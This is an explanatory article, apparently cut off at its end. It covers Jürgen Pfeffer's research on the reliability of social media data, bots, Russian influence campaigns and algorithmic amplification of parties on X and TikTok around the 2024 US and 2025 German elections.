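# Jürgen Pfeffer on social media, AI and election integrity in Germany and the US

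## Who Jürgen Pfeffer is and how he measures social media

Jürgen Pfeffer is Professor of Computational Social Science at the Technical University of Munich. His field uses large data sets and software to study how people behave in groups. Pfeffer has mostly studied social media, both the outrage and political messages that spread there and the reliability of the data. He studied computer science in Vienna, worked for ten years in consulting and non-university research, and took a doctorate in business informatics in 2010. He then moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he became an assistant research professor in 2012. He became a professor in Munich on 1 March 2016, according to the university's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Jürgen Pfeffer*. His publications include a 2024 comparison of partisan toxicity across countries, led by Max Falkenberg, and a 2026 book on AI and the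 power of technology companies, both listed on the university's page *Chair of Computational Social Science*.

His subject became a public concern in two recent elections. On 5 November 2024, Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris for the US presidency by 312 electoral votes to 226 and by about 1.5 percentage points in the popular vote. Germany's governing coalition collapsed the next day, and Hemmelmann describes the short campaign that followed as intense. The conservative CDU/CSU won the federal election of 23 February 2025 with 28.5 percent of the vote, and the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) came second with 20.8 percent, about twice its share in 2021.

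Before the American vote, Science Media Center's *Desinformation vor der US-Wahl 2024* (2024), a notice for journalists, addressed disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread to deceive. Forecasts pointed to a close result, and attention had turned to Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. At the Science Media Center (2024) press briefing, the moderator added that progress in AI had increased the fear, since fabricated images and videos were an obvious means of manipulation. In Germany, concern centred more on one party, the AfD, which had more TikTok followers than its rivals and which Musk was promoting on X, as Science Media Center's *Wirkung sozialer Medien im Wahlkampf* noted. Researchers also warned of Russian-linked bots that spread fake terror threats, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Russian-linked bots sow fear, distrust ahead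 of German vote, researchers find* (2025). However, Science Media Center's *Soziale Medien, Recht und die Wahl in Deutschland* (2025), summarising the research just before the vote, noted that disinformation and social media cannot by themselves explain polarisation or the success of populist parties.

### What platform data measure

Claims about online manipulation mostly rest on data from the platforms. Pfeffer's central question is whether such data show what people do, or are a product of the platform and the ways it provides access to data. Suppose posts praising one party double within a week. More supporters may be posting, or a few hundred automated accounts may be responsible. The company may also have changed its recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which posts a user sees, in a way that encouraged such posts. Or the increase may exist only in the sample that the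 company gives researchers.

Pfeffer and Derek Ruths, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, described these problems in a commentary in the journal *Science* in November 2014. By then, thousands of papers a year used social media data, according to Spice in *Using Social Media For Large Behavioral Studies Is Fast and Cheap*. A large data set does not remove distortions such as population bias, although many researchers hoped it would. Women aged 25 to 34 with an average household income of $100,000 dominated Pinterest at the time, so a larger sample of Pinterest users would still over-represent them.

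Platform effects are harder to see. Twitter linked every retweet to the original post rather than to the copy the user had passed on, so researchers could not follow a message's path in the data, which makes it harder to trace a campaign. Some accounts also have no ordinary person behind them, including social bots, which pass for people but are run wholly or partly by software, and celebrity accounts managed by professionals. By late 2014, half of the Twitter accounts opened in 2013 were already gone, but a lone researcher had little chance of spotting such accounts in a data set.

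Ruths and Pfeffer also criticised the way researchers used the data. Journals prefer positive findings, so several groups can report that they predicted an event from tweets while failed attempts go unpublished. Election forecasts were a known example. They compared their field to polling in the 1948 US election, when telephone surveys that had reached too few Truman voters led the *Chicago Tribune* to wrongly announce his defeat. Pollsters responded by improving their methods, and Ruths and Pfeffer wanted social media researchers to do the same.

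Pfeffer was still concerned about this in 2025. LIfBi's *When ChatGPT calculates morality* (2025) reports a lecture in which he argued that researchers can hardly judge the quality of the new data sources and that carefully drawn samples remain irreplaceable.

### Testing Twitter's data

Much of his work compares the data a platform provides with a more complete source. Around 2012, Twitter offered researchers two main ways to get its data. The free Streaming API (an interface that lets outside programs collect data from a platform) returned tweets that matched a set of search terms, but never more than 1 percent of all tweets at a given time. The Firehose returned everything, at a high price. In *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013) ran the same query about Syria on both for 28 days. The Firehose returned 1,280,344 tweets and the Streaming API 528,592. On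 an average day the Streaming API covered 43.5 percent of the total, and its coverage fell when traffic on the topic rose.

A thin sample can still be a fair one, so the team compared the most frequent hashtags in the two streams. They used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of hashtags and checks whether both lists put them in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in opposite order, while T₁ and T₂ count ties that occur in only one of the lists. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The two streams agreed fairly well on lists of several hundred hashtags. For the top few hashtags, the free stream was often misleading, and on some days the correlation was negative. The team also drew random samples of the same size from the Firehose 100 times, and these gave the right top hashtags, so the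 problem was how Twitter selected the tweets. On an average day, the free stream also identified only about four of the ten most widely retweeted users. Many studies of a campaign report short lists of leading hashtags and accounts, which were the least reliable results from the free data.

Twitter also offered a free random sample of about 1 percent of all tweets, and *When is it Biased?* (2014) proposed using it to find periods when the filtered stream was biased. The random sample was a poor replacement for the filtered stream. For a query that matches a tenth of all tweets, filtering the random sample leaves 0.1 percent of Twitter's total volume, a tenth of what the filtered stream would supply. In 2018, Pfeffer and two co-authors showed that outsiders could tamper with the random sample as well.

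Access improved when Twitter's Academic API opened the whole archive of public tweets to researchers. In *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022; conference proceedings 2023) tested whether the API returned every tweet. They first posted 3,400 tweets containing a random string of characters and retrieved all of them. They then searched for tweets from 20 waves of online outrage from 2011 to 2014, for which they still had an old 10 percent sample of 165,267 tweets. The search missed 90,908 of these. Twitter's error messages showed that users or the company had deleted or hidden nearly all of the missing tweets, and only 421 were still on the platform. The API therefore returned almost every tweet that was still on Twitter.

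What was left is the catch. About 6 percent of tweets vanished within a day and nearly 11 percent within ten days. For tweets at least a month old, the surviving share followed the curve

f(days) = 0.40 · exp(−0.0017 · days) + 0.46

which puts it at roughly two thirds after a year. The losses are not random either. When Twitter suspended an account, as it had Donald Trump's, all its tweets disappeared from the archive along with every retweet of them. Someone who collects data on abuse a year after an election may, as Pfeffer and colleagues warned, end up studying how well the platform removed it. The same holds for bots.

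The largest of these projects avoided most of the decay by collecting tweets almost live. In *Just Another Day on Twitter*, Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023) describe how 80 scholars pooled their access to collect 24 hours of tweets, starting on the afternoon of 20 September 2022 (UTC). The Academic API did not allow a search for all tweets, so the team searched for tweets in any of Twitter's 74 language codes, excluding those that contained a certain long random string, which none did. They split the day into 86,400 one-second queries and ran each exactly ten minutes after the second it covered.

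The team collected 374,937,971 tweets from 40,199,195 accounts. About 175,000 accounts, or 0.44 percent, wrote half of the tweets. Only about a fifth of the tweets were original posts, and the rest were retweets, replies and quotations. Among the 500 most common hashtags, those the team classed as politics made up 4.7 percent of uses, and those about the protests in Iran, which were counted separately, made up 16.6 percent. Nearly 20 percent of accounts scored above 0.5 on BotometerLite, a program that rates how bot-like an account looks. The team acknowledged that this figure depends heavily on the program and on the definition of a bot. It also leaves out accounts that never post and only inflate follower counts.

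Researchers can no longer study the platform in the same way. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter five weeks after the collection, and X ended free academic access to its data in 2023. This also affects the finished data set, because Twitter's terms allowed Pfeffer and colleagues to publish only the tweets' ID numbers, and turning a number back into a tweet requires access to the API. The team instead invited other researchers to come to them with ideas.

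### A complete hour of TikTok

TikTok never offered anything like the Academic API. Its search stops at 1,000 results for a hashtag. Its research API, open to selected scholars, returns figures that differ from those on the website and no posts from Canada. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025), including Pfeffer, found a way around the limits of both tools in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, which a journal published in 2026.

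The method starts from the ID that TikTok assigns to every video, a number of 64 binary digits, or bits. The first 32 bits record the second at which the post entered the system, and the next ten record the millisecond. The last 22 could take about 4.2 million values, far too many to try for each millisecond. The team therefore gathered some 225,000 existing posts from different parts of the world to see which values TikTok uses. It uses only a small share of them, because these bits hold information such as the type of object (video, user or comment) and, apparently, the data centre that created it. That left 504 combinations per millisecond, or about 1.8 billion candidate IDs per hour.

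The researchers then requested the web address for each candidate. If the video existed, TikTok redirected them to its page. If it was deleted, private or under review, the error message showed that. Only 0.8 percent of requests found anything. A cluster of Raspberry Pis, small and cheap computers, took five months to check one full hour on 10 April 2024 and one minute from each hour of the surrounding day.

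Steel and colleagues estimated how complete the slice is with the Good-Turing estimator, a statistical method that infers the chance of meeting an unknown ID pattern from how many known patterns have turned up only once. It gave a coverage of 99.97 percent overall and 99.94 percent for Germany. The estimate depends on the posts used, which came from lists of known accounts and from hashtag searches. As a more direct check, the team collected fresh posts under the hashtags for four further countries. Their patterns would have caught 97 percent of the posts for India but only 91 percent of those for Russia. The figure of "more than 99 percent" is probably right for Germany and North America and somewhat too high for other regions.

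The team found 5.2 million accessible videos from that hour, out of about 12 million that users had originally created, and estimated 269 million new posts for the whole day. Around 23 percent of all posts had been deleted by the time of collection, and another 23 percent were private. Posts from the US averaged 6,300 views, compared with 2,200 worldwide. Users or TikTok had labelled 0.5 percent of posts as AI-generated, which is a minimum because the team also found unlabelled ones. For election research, the totals matter more than these details. A platform amplifies a party if it shows the party's content more often than some baseline would predict. One such baseline is the party's share of all posts, which researchers cannot calculate without knowing how many posts there are.

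The method has limits that would be a problem in an election campaign. The team fetched the first posts two months after publication and the last after seven, and deletions rose from 12 percent of posts after 26 days to 20 percent after 215. At that speed, no one could collect the posts from the last weeks before a vote. Trying only the most productive ID patterns would save a great deal of time but miss some posts. The method is also largely unable to detect bots. Five accounts posted between 1,500 and 6,000 videos each within the hour, with an average of 1.9 views, but such crude cases give only a lower bound on the number of bots. The method also depends on an ID format that TikTok can change at any time. View counts don't show which users saw a video or why the algorithm chose it for them.

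### Access during the two campaigns and since

Researchers who followed the campaigns worked with much narrower material. Some paid for access to X data or used data from others who had paid. In *The Musk Effect*, Marsh and Scott (2025) used data from Meltwater, a commercial monitoring tool, to analyse X posts by German politicians and by groups opposed to the far right. Das Progressive Zentrum (2025), a Berlin think tank, examined 4,601 TikTok videos from 252 accounts of parties and politicians between 1 January and election day, along with 13,669 Instagram videos.

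Researchers could thus collect public posts from known accounts, but not the platforms' own records of which posts the algorithm had shown to which users. They had to approximate those records with test accounts or data donated by volunteers. When HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, asked whether X had changed its algorithm in favour of the AfD's candidate Alice Weidel, it had to look for signs in follower and view counts. At the same time, the European Commission was demanding the internal information from X.

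On paper, EU law gives researchers more access. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and TikTok, to give qualified researchers access to publicly visible data without undue delay. Researchers can also apply for internal data through a national regulator, which vets them and then sends the platform a request. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which under the act include harm to elections. A study of the German campaign easily meets this condition, but researchers studying the American campaign would have to show that their work has some bearing on Europe.

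The second route, to internal data, came too late for both elections because the Commission's detailed rules for it took effect only on 29 October 2025. Enforcement of the right to public data started earlier but moved slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over researchers' access to data, and provisionally found a breach on that point in July 2024. In October 2025, after both votes, it provisionally found that TikTok was making access to public data too burdensome, and in December it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers. In late 2026 the procedure for internal data is about a year old. It could in principle give researchers a record of what users were shown, which Pfeffer's methods cannot provide. But researchers must apply for specified data case by case, and the procedure does not restore the open archive search that his group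 used to copy a day of Twitter.

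## Bots and foreign influence campaigns

In 2017, after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first victory, the magazine ÖkologiePolitik asked Pfeffer how likely hackers and disinformation campaigns were to decide a German election. In the interview, *Die Motivation vieler Fake-News-Anbieter ist wirtschaftlich*, he said that hackers could do little and that directly manipulating a result was practically impossible as long as Germans voted mainly with pen and paper. Voting machines or online voting would change that. He said indirect manipulation was already happening, starting with the parties' ordinary advertising, but he also saw more and more targeted disinformation that incited people against particular groups. He thought such stories could polarise a society and so affect how people vote.

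Pfeffer said that people have always lied, but that false stories could now cross a country in minutes and senders could use personal data to tailor them to a single reader. He also warned against overlooking money. If millions of people read a story, they see millions of advertisements, and the site's owner earns tens of thousands of euros. He thought money was the motive for many sellers of fake news and bot operators, but he did not estimate how many.

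In a talk from about the same time, he explained that a bot monitors a platform, waits for an event and then acts. For example, it might like or retweet a tweet that mentions a certain account. In *Stimmungsmache mit Fake News und Social Bots*, Pfeffer saw no way to prevent or ban bots because they are so easy to make. On one slide, he answers the question of whether bots can influence elections with "Nein, aber…" (no, but), followed by an arrow from polarisation to radicalisation. According to the talk, bots mainly manipulate the media and people's perception, for instance by distorting rankings. Journalists used Twitter as a "radar" for stories, so a topic inflated by a few accounts could reach people who had never used Twitter.

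His remedies were open data and algorithms, more pressure on Facebook, attention to the business behind false stories, and citizens who work out for themselves which sources to trust. He expected little from fact-checking, because people look for information that confirms what they already believe. None of his remedies was aimed at a foreign government. By contrast, *Einflussnahme russischer Desinformation* (Frühwirth, 2025), a policy paper on countermeasures, starts with measures against those who run the campaigns.

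### How 100 accounts distorted Twitter's sample

In *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (2018), Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter tested how easily bots could distort the picture analysts get from Twitter's free 1 percent sample, which the company described as random. Each tweet received an ID that recorded when it reached Twitter's servers, to the millisecond. Earlier research had found that the sample consisted of tweets that arrived between milliseconds 657 and 666 of each second. Those ten milliseconds are 1 percent of a second, and nobody can time a click that precisely, so the selection was close to random for tweets sent by hand.

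A program can hit the window, however. The arrival time is

tₐ = tₛ + t_δ

where tₛ is the millisecond at which the program sends the tweet and t_δ is the delay, including any difference between the two computers' clocks. Twitter returned the ID of every tweet to its sender, so a program could read off the arrival time and calculate the delay. If the delay is 140 milliseconds, a tweet sent at millisecond 520 arrives at 660, inside the window.

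The team tried this in the last days before the 2016 US election, using 100 accounts and one office computer. They sent about 21,000 tweets, of which 15,207 appeared in the sample. Random selection would have included about 210. In one experiment, they sent 2,000 tweets with the hashtag #trump, and 1,222 appeared in the sample, quadrupling the hashtag's volume there. Anyone who assumed the sample was random would have inferred about 120,000 additional tweets. The tweets consisted of random cheerful words and raised the sample's score for positive emotion about tenfold.

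BioMed Central's *Twitter's tampered samples* (2019), a blog post about the study, puts the chance of a timed tweet entering the sample at 80 percent, within the 60 to 90 percent that the team recorded. Suppose people write 10,000 tweets about a candidate in a day, and 100 of them enter the sample. If an operator adds 250 timed tweets, 200 of them get in at that rate. An analyst finds 300 tweets in the sample, multiplies by 100 and reports 30,000. Interest in the candidate seems to have tripled, although the number of tweets has risen by only 2.5 percent.

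The manipulation can work even if no voter reads any of the 250 tweets, as long as a journalist or campaign adviser trusts the sample and reports widespread enthusiasm. The experiment showed that bots could mislead analysts, but it did not test whether journalists or advisers would believe and report the false result.

The team also examined the 1,000 most frequent accounts in the sample from October and November 2016 to find any that were already over-represented. Five were probably gaming the sample on purpose. They linked to clickbait sites, which fits Pfeffer's view that many operators are after money. Another 39 belonged to companies that Twitter apparently allowed to exceed its posting limit. The researchers found no sign of large-scale deliberate tampering. The flaw could have been abused for political ends, but there is no evidence that anyone did so.

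Eleven more accounts were over-represented by accident. When a bot posts at exact intervals, such as one reporting the temperature every ten minutes, its tweets reach the server at nearly the same millisecond each time, so they tend to hit the window repeatedly or miss it altogether. The team's own test bot posted 4,512 tweets, one every 42 seconds. *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* shows that none of them fell within the window, whereas a random sample would have caught about 45. Anyone who used the sample to count bots would have seen far too many tweets from some bots and none from most others.

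The researchers can be criticized for deliberately distorting data about an election days before the vote. They used meaningless text, deleted the tweets afterwards and published the tweet IDs so that others could remove the tweets from their data. They also broke Twitter's automation rules, which they considered necessary because the company kept its sampling method secret. Pfeffer and colleagues knowingly broke the terms of service again when they tested the Academic API in 2022, and defended this on similar grounds. The 1 percent sample no longer exists, but any sample would have the same weakness if a company selected the data by a feature that the sender controls.

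### Do the bots exist?

Florian Gallwitz, a media researcher in Nuremberg, and the data journalist Michael Kreil reject most of the research on social bots. In *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, they argue that there is no evidence that human-like "opinion robots" exist. In a statement for the German parliament's commission on AI, Gallwitz wrote that a small circle of researchers had used questionable methods and labelled countless real people as bots, and that these false detections fully explain the alleged finds.

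This can happen when people far outnumber bots. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a program that recognises 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of people will flag 90 bots and 495 people, so about 85 percent of the accounts it flags are human. That share rises as bots become rarer. Researchers also seldom know for certain which accounts are automated, so they cannot easily check their programs. Klinger, in *Computational Propaganda and the Future of Democratic Elections*, calls this the ground-truth problem and adds that researchers lack data access and standard tools.

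The stronger claim, that social bots do not exist, no longer holds. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm, which used AI to create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American. Investigators had traced the operation rather than relying on a program that guesses from an account's behaviour whether it is a bot. The case does not show that earlier estimates of millions of bots were right.

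The objection hardly affects Pfeffer's main result, because his team built its own bots and knew what they were. The team found the over-represented accounts from their posting times and volumes and inspected them by hand. But the objection does affect the totals in the 2018 paper. Its figure of 30 to 50 million bots on Twitter comes from applying another group's estimate, that 9 to 15 percent of accounts are bots, to 328 million users. The team then assumed that 4.5 percent of these bots post at fixed intervals and get into the sample by accident, which gave 1.3 to 2.2 million such bots. The 4.5 percent seems to come from the eleven accounts mentioned above, out of about 250 extremely active ones. Such a small and unusual group is weak evidence about bots in general, even if the 9 to 15 percent is correct. The same objection applies to the share of bot-like accounts in the 2022 day of Twitter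 data.

Some researchers think automation matters less than the dispute suggests. Klinger sees the artificial amplification of certain messages and authors as the threat. According to bidt's *The effect of social bots on political discussions in social networks*, the influence of political bots is more likely a "phantom", because organised groups of people run most of the campaigns and use bots as one tool among several.

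Pfeffer's university has also published the headline that social bots are "mostly harmless", which Hochschule für Politik München's *HfP in the Media* lists without naming anyone. The view is Simon Hegelich's, from an interview with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. According to the school's summary, Hegelich thinks people often overestimate the danger, which lies more in making some topics seem more relevant than they are. Pfeffer said something similar in 2017, but the headline should not be attributed to him.

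### The campaigns of 2024 and 2025

Pfeffer said little about bots in the two election years. His slides for a 2024 lecture, *De-Generative Democracy*, published by a research centre at TU Wien, list bots among the "side effects of free speech", alongside fake news, online firestorms, hate speech and polarisation. The slides are about AI and fundamental rights and name no foreign state or campaign. The selected publications on his chair's page at the Technical University of Munich include no study of bots in either election. The two elections can therefore test only the general claims he made in 2017.

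Foreign influence campaigns, covert efforts on behalf of one state to shift opinion in another, were widespread before the US election. In *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, Menczer (2024) names Russia, China, Iran and Israel among the countries behind them and says they use social bots, influencers, media companies and generative AI. Three Russian campaigns stood out in Germany.

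Doppelgänger copies the websites of real news outlets, fills them with invented articles and spreads the links through fake accounts. It comes closest to the usual idea of a bot campaign. About a year before the federal election, analysts at the German Foreign Office found more than 50,000 fake accounts in coordinated German-language campaigns in one month, according to Odessa Journal's *The German Ministry of Foreign Affairs is concerned about extensive Russian disinformation*, which retells a report in *Der Spiegel*.

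Storm-1516 relies more on the story than on the number of accounts. Its operators stage videos with supposed witnesses, publish them on made-up news sites and have influencers spread them. In the German campaign, they accused leading politicians of invented offences. Shortly before the vote, fake videos appeared to show AfD votes being shredded in Hamburg and ballot papers in Leipzig that didn't list the party. In December 2025, the German government publicly blamed Russia for the campaign. The ballot videos reveal a gap in Pfeffer's argument about pen and paper, because voting on paper protects the count but doesn't stop fake videos from damaging people's trust in it.

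Operation Overload fits his view of bots best. It produces fake videos with the logos of media outlets and public authorities, and sends them to newsrooms and fact-checkers with a request to verify them. Checking them takes up journalists' time, and if they publish a correction, more people hear of the fake. The false terror threats that The Jerusalem Post reported before the German vote were similar.

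It is not always clear who runs a bot network. In February 2025 Thomas Escritt reported for Reuters on "Geist", a network of bots on X that attacked the conservative candidate Friedrich Merz with AI-generated pictures. Most of its accounts were created in December and at first posted bland, apolitical messages. Merz supported Ukraine, so the attacks on him suited Russia, but the network's operators remained unknown.

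US authorities were unusually quick to name those responsible. In August 2024 the intelligence agencies blamed Iran for hacking Trump's campaign. The hackers offered stolen material to journalists and to people connected with the rival campaign. Paper ballots don't protect against this either, since the hackers were after documents, not votes. In late October the agencies blamed Russia for a fake video of someone tearing up ballots for Trump in Pennsylvania. These campaigns also weaken Pfeffer's point about money, at least for the best-known cases, because the states that pay for them have political aims, even if contractors and influencers may earn from them.

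### From posts to votes

Reports on such campaigns often give the number of posts or accounts, which indicates how much effort went in but not how many people saw the posts, let alone changed their vote. The 50,000 accounts in the Foreign Office's analysis may have reached mostly other bots.

An American case provides figures for the first two steps. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which paid well-known commentators for videos. According to the indictment, the company had posted nearly 2,000 videos, which had more than 16 million views on YouTube. That averages about 8,000 views per video. One person can account for many views, and many viewers probably already agreed with the commentators. The indictment contains no estimate of the effect on votes.

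*Wirkung russischer Social-Media-Kampagne geringer als oft angenommen* (Technical University of Munich, 2024) describes a study in about 20 European and American countries, which found that most people did not believe Russia's false claims about the war in Ukraine, even if they often used social media. Their general receptiveness to conspiracy theories mattered more. The study was about the war, not an election, but it suggests that such claims persuade far fewer people than they reach.

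Two days before the German vote, the moderator of a Science Media Center Germany (2025) briefing said disinformation had so far been more of a side issue in the campaign. Judith Möller, a communication researcher quoted in DW's *Does social media influence elections?* (2025), said that media of all kinds have only a very small impact on how people vote. This supports the "no" in Pfeffer's 2017 answer. The "but", which concerns polarisation, is harder to test because polarisation builds up over years and has many causes. Before the American vote, the Science Media Center noted that even a small effect could matter in a very close election. In such an election, many other factors could matter too.

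The question came up again before the state elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin in September 2026. Reports of possible influence or disinformation campaigns were increasing, according to the introduction to *Einfluss sozialer Medien auf die Landtagswahlen im September 2026*, a press briefing with Humprecht, Kleinen-von Königslöw and Ohme (2026). According to the same introduction, researchers can hardly measure what social media posts contribute to a voting decision. Most people's political attitudes are already firm, and when studies find an effect on attitudes, it often fades quickly.

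A month later, a false story was circulating that online hatred had declined because Ukraine had attacked Russian data centres. Inan (2026), in the *Der Spiegel* opinion piece *Glauben Sie dem Internet kein Wort. Niemals!*, pointed out that this was disinformation. The story was plausible only to people who already believed that Russian bots produced much of the hatred they saw online.

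## How platforms amplify parties

A party can gain a large audience online without any bots. When its politicians and supporters post, some of the first people to see the posts like them, share them or reply. The recommendation algorithm uses these reactions to predict who else might react, and shows the posts to more people, many of whom don't follow the party. Their reactions feed into the next prediction, so the algorithm can multiply the initial advantage of a party with many active supporters. At the Science Media Center briefing two days before the German election, one speaker said that parties' posts mostly reach their own supporters at first. Some parties use polarising or provocative content to reach other people.

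A platform's owner can change this process by giving replies more weight than likes, showing fewer posts of a certain kind or boosting particular accounts, and outsiders see only the result. An owner with a huge following can also help a party by posting about it, without changing the software.

Pfeffer's most direct statement on the AfD is in *The Open Future and Its Enemies*, a book he wrote with a journalist and a lawyer (Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz, 2026). The three argue that platforms let anyone make money from excitement and scandal, and that the resulting cynicism shapes how entire right-wing populist parties such as the AfD communicate. They don't resolve whether crude algorithms made politics crude or the other way round, calling it a "chicken-and-egg problem". The passage has no figures on the AfD's reach and doesn't discuss TikTok or Musk's conduct on X. Other research, including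 a study Pfeffer co-authored, can at least test whether platforms reward hostility and whether feeds favour certain parties.

### Do attacks on opponents win reach?

Falkenberg, Zollo, Pfeffer and two colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of partisan toxicity and engagement reveal the common structure*, studied how political opponents treat each other online. They combined a list of elected politicians with the complete day of Twitter data that Pfeffer's team had collected in September 2022. Nine countries had enough political activity that day: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Turkey, the UK and the US. The final data covered about 140,000 users and 1,837 politicians.

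The team inferred each user's political side from retweets, since people mostly retweet politicians they agree with. For each country, they made a table with a row for every user, a column for every politician and the number of retweets in each cell. They then calculated

S = D_r^(−1/2) · (P − rc) · D_c^(−1/2)

P is the table divided by the total number of retweets, and r and c contain its row and column sums. The product rc gives the values expected if users had no political preferences and retweeted politicians in proportion to their popularity. Subtracting rc from P leaves the preferences. D_r and D_c contain the same sums and adjust for very active users and very popular politicians. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then finds the main line along which users differ and places people who retweet similar politicians close together on it.

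In every country, users formed two main clusters. The team called everyone below zero on the scale "left" and everyone above it "right", but these labels are misleading in Germany, where supporters of the governing coalition were on one side and most supporters of the AfD and the Left party were on the other. Falkenberg and colleagues link this to both parties' criticism of the government's position on the war in Ukraine.

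A post counted as in-group if it mentioned a user on the author's side, and as out-group if it mentioned someone on the other side. An AfD supporter who insulted a Left politician was therefore usually talking to the in-group. Software rated each post's toxicity, which is the probability that a reader would find it rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion.

Out-group posts were more toxic than in-group posts in all nine countries. This was true of both left and right, except in Britain, where the right was more toxic towards its own side, probably because of conflict between Conservatives and parties further right. Neither left nor right was consistently more toxic. Opponents also rarely talked to each other. Users mentioned each other in only 2.2 percent of out-group pairs, compared with 8.2 percent of in-group pairs.

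The team measured engagement by the number of likes a post had received ten minutes after it appeared. The share of posts with no likes ranged from 66 percent in Poland to 78 percent in the US. On average, out-group posts received fewer likes than in-group posts, although the difference in Canada was not statistically significant. The most toxic tenth of posts also received fewer likes than the others, except in Germany, where the difference was not significant.

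These results suggest that attacking opponents does not reliably win reach, but they only cover posts that mention an opponent's account. If a politician writes that the Greens are ruining the country and tags nobody, the post does not count as an out-group interaction. Earlier research had found that hostility towards the other side strongly predicts engagement. Likes after ten minutes also reflect only the start of a post's spread.

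The study can't show whether toxic posts got few likes because users disliked them or because Twitter's algorithm showed them to fewer people. The data also come from a single day, before Musk's takeover.

On TikTok during the German campaign, hostility was associated with greater reach. Solovev, Drolsbach and colleagues (2025) collected 25,292 videos for *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election*. The videos came from 727 accounts of politicians and parties and were posted between May 2024 and the close of polls. A language model checked the transcripts for hostility towards other groups, and 20 German speakers reviewed a sample of 100 videos. About 78 percent of the AfD's videos contained such hostility, against 61 percent for the Left and 49 percent overall.

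The team then used a regression to compare videos while holding other features constant, such as party, length and emotional tone. Hostile videos had about 37 percent more views (a coefficient of 0.316 on a logarithmic scale) and 57 percent more shares. Videos in which politicians tried hard to seem relatable had 36.5 percent fewer views than those in which they hardly tried.

Hostility explains only part of the AfD's success, however. In the same model, which adjusts for content, AfD videos had 128 percent more views than SPD videos, and the Left's had 125 percent more. These parties may have had keener supporters, better videos or more recommendations from TikTok's algorithm. Solovev and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because view counts depend on both what TikTok recommends and what users choose to watch.

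The two studies are compatible because Falkenberg and colleagues examined mostly ordinary users who addressed an opponent directly, while the TikTok study examined politicians who talked about other groups to an audience. A party may gain much more from complaining about its opponents than from arguing with them.

### Musk and the "For You" feed

Musk first publicly supported the AfD on 20 December 2024, when he wrote on X that only the party could save Germany. According to HIIG, he made the same case in the newspaper *Die Welt* on 28 December and held a public conversation with Alice Weidel on X on 9 January. He held no comparable conversation with any other German party. On 25 January, he appeared by video at an AfD campaign event in Halle.

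*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* describes an audit of what X showed its users. The researchers set up two nearly identical test accounts, each following 64 users, with seven to nine politicians from each of eight parties. For four weeks in January 2025, they saved the first 35 posts of the default "For You" feed every half hour. They also collected the posts of 436 German politicians to compare how much each party posted with how often its posts appeared in the feed.

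| Party | Share of politicians' posts | Share of politicians' appearances in the feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 15.2% | 37.9% | 2.5 |
| BSW | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
| CDU | 13.5% | 9.9% | 0.73 |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 0.22 |
| SPD | 12.5% | 1.0% | 0.08 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that a party appeared as often as expected from its output. The AfD appeared two and a half times as often as expected, and the SPD about a twelfth as often. The percentages must refer only to politicians' posts, because most of the feed came from other people. Musk's account appeared most often, followed by that of Alex Jones, an American far-right radio host.

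The BSW, a small left-wing populist party, has the highest ratio, but this is misleading because the test accounts followed about as many BSW politicians as SPD politicians, although the BSW produced far fewer posts in total. Another baseline assumes that users who follow all eight parties equally should see them equally often, which would give each party a 12.5 percent share. The BSW gets slightly less than that, while the AfD still gets three times that share and the SPD still hardly appears. The AfD finding is therefore much more robust than the BSW finding.

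Popularity explains some of the imbalance. AfD posts received more likes and retweets than those of other parties, and engagement with them was about twice as high in January as from mid-November to mid-December. Engagement with Weidel's posts in particular rose sharply after Musk's first endorsement. He could have caused this without changing the algorithm, since his followers' likes were enough to move her posts up.

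The researchers therefore ran a regression that controlled for views, likes, retweets, quotes and replies, and for whether the test accounts followed the author. AfD, BSW and CSU posts still appeared more often than expected, while SPD and Green posts did not. A deliberate preference could explain this, although the CSU is a mainstream conservative party that Musk had not endorsed. The topic or format of the posts might also explain it. The audit shows that X amplified the AfD for these two accounts, but it does not establish the cause.

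Much of the attention on X did not come from German voters either. Marsh and Scott found that Weidel's exchanges with Musk drove much of the engagement with the AfD, and that many of the accounts involved were English-language. Polls that users ran on X put the AfD at 44 percent on average, the Greens at 38 and the CDU at 12. The AfD's election result was less than half its average in these polls. Pfeffer's warning about samples applies here, because anyone who treated X users as representative of the electorate would have badly misjudged the election.

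In the US, Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman shot at Trump at a rally, and later spent more than $250 million supporting his campaign. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X* (2024), found that engagement with Musk's posts jumped around the date of the endorsement. Views more than doubled and retweets more than tripled. The Republican-leaning accounts in their sample also gained views relative to the Democratic-leaning ones, but not likes or retweets.

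A change to the algorithm could produce this pattern, particularly the extra views without extra reactions. But the jump coincided with the assassination attempt on Trump and Musk's endorsement of him, which would have drawn attention to Musk anyway. The study also covered few accounts and was done without access to X's internal records. Its findings are a reason to demand those records, but they don't establish that X favoured Trump.

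### What young users saw

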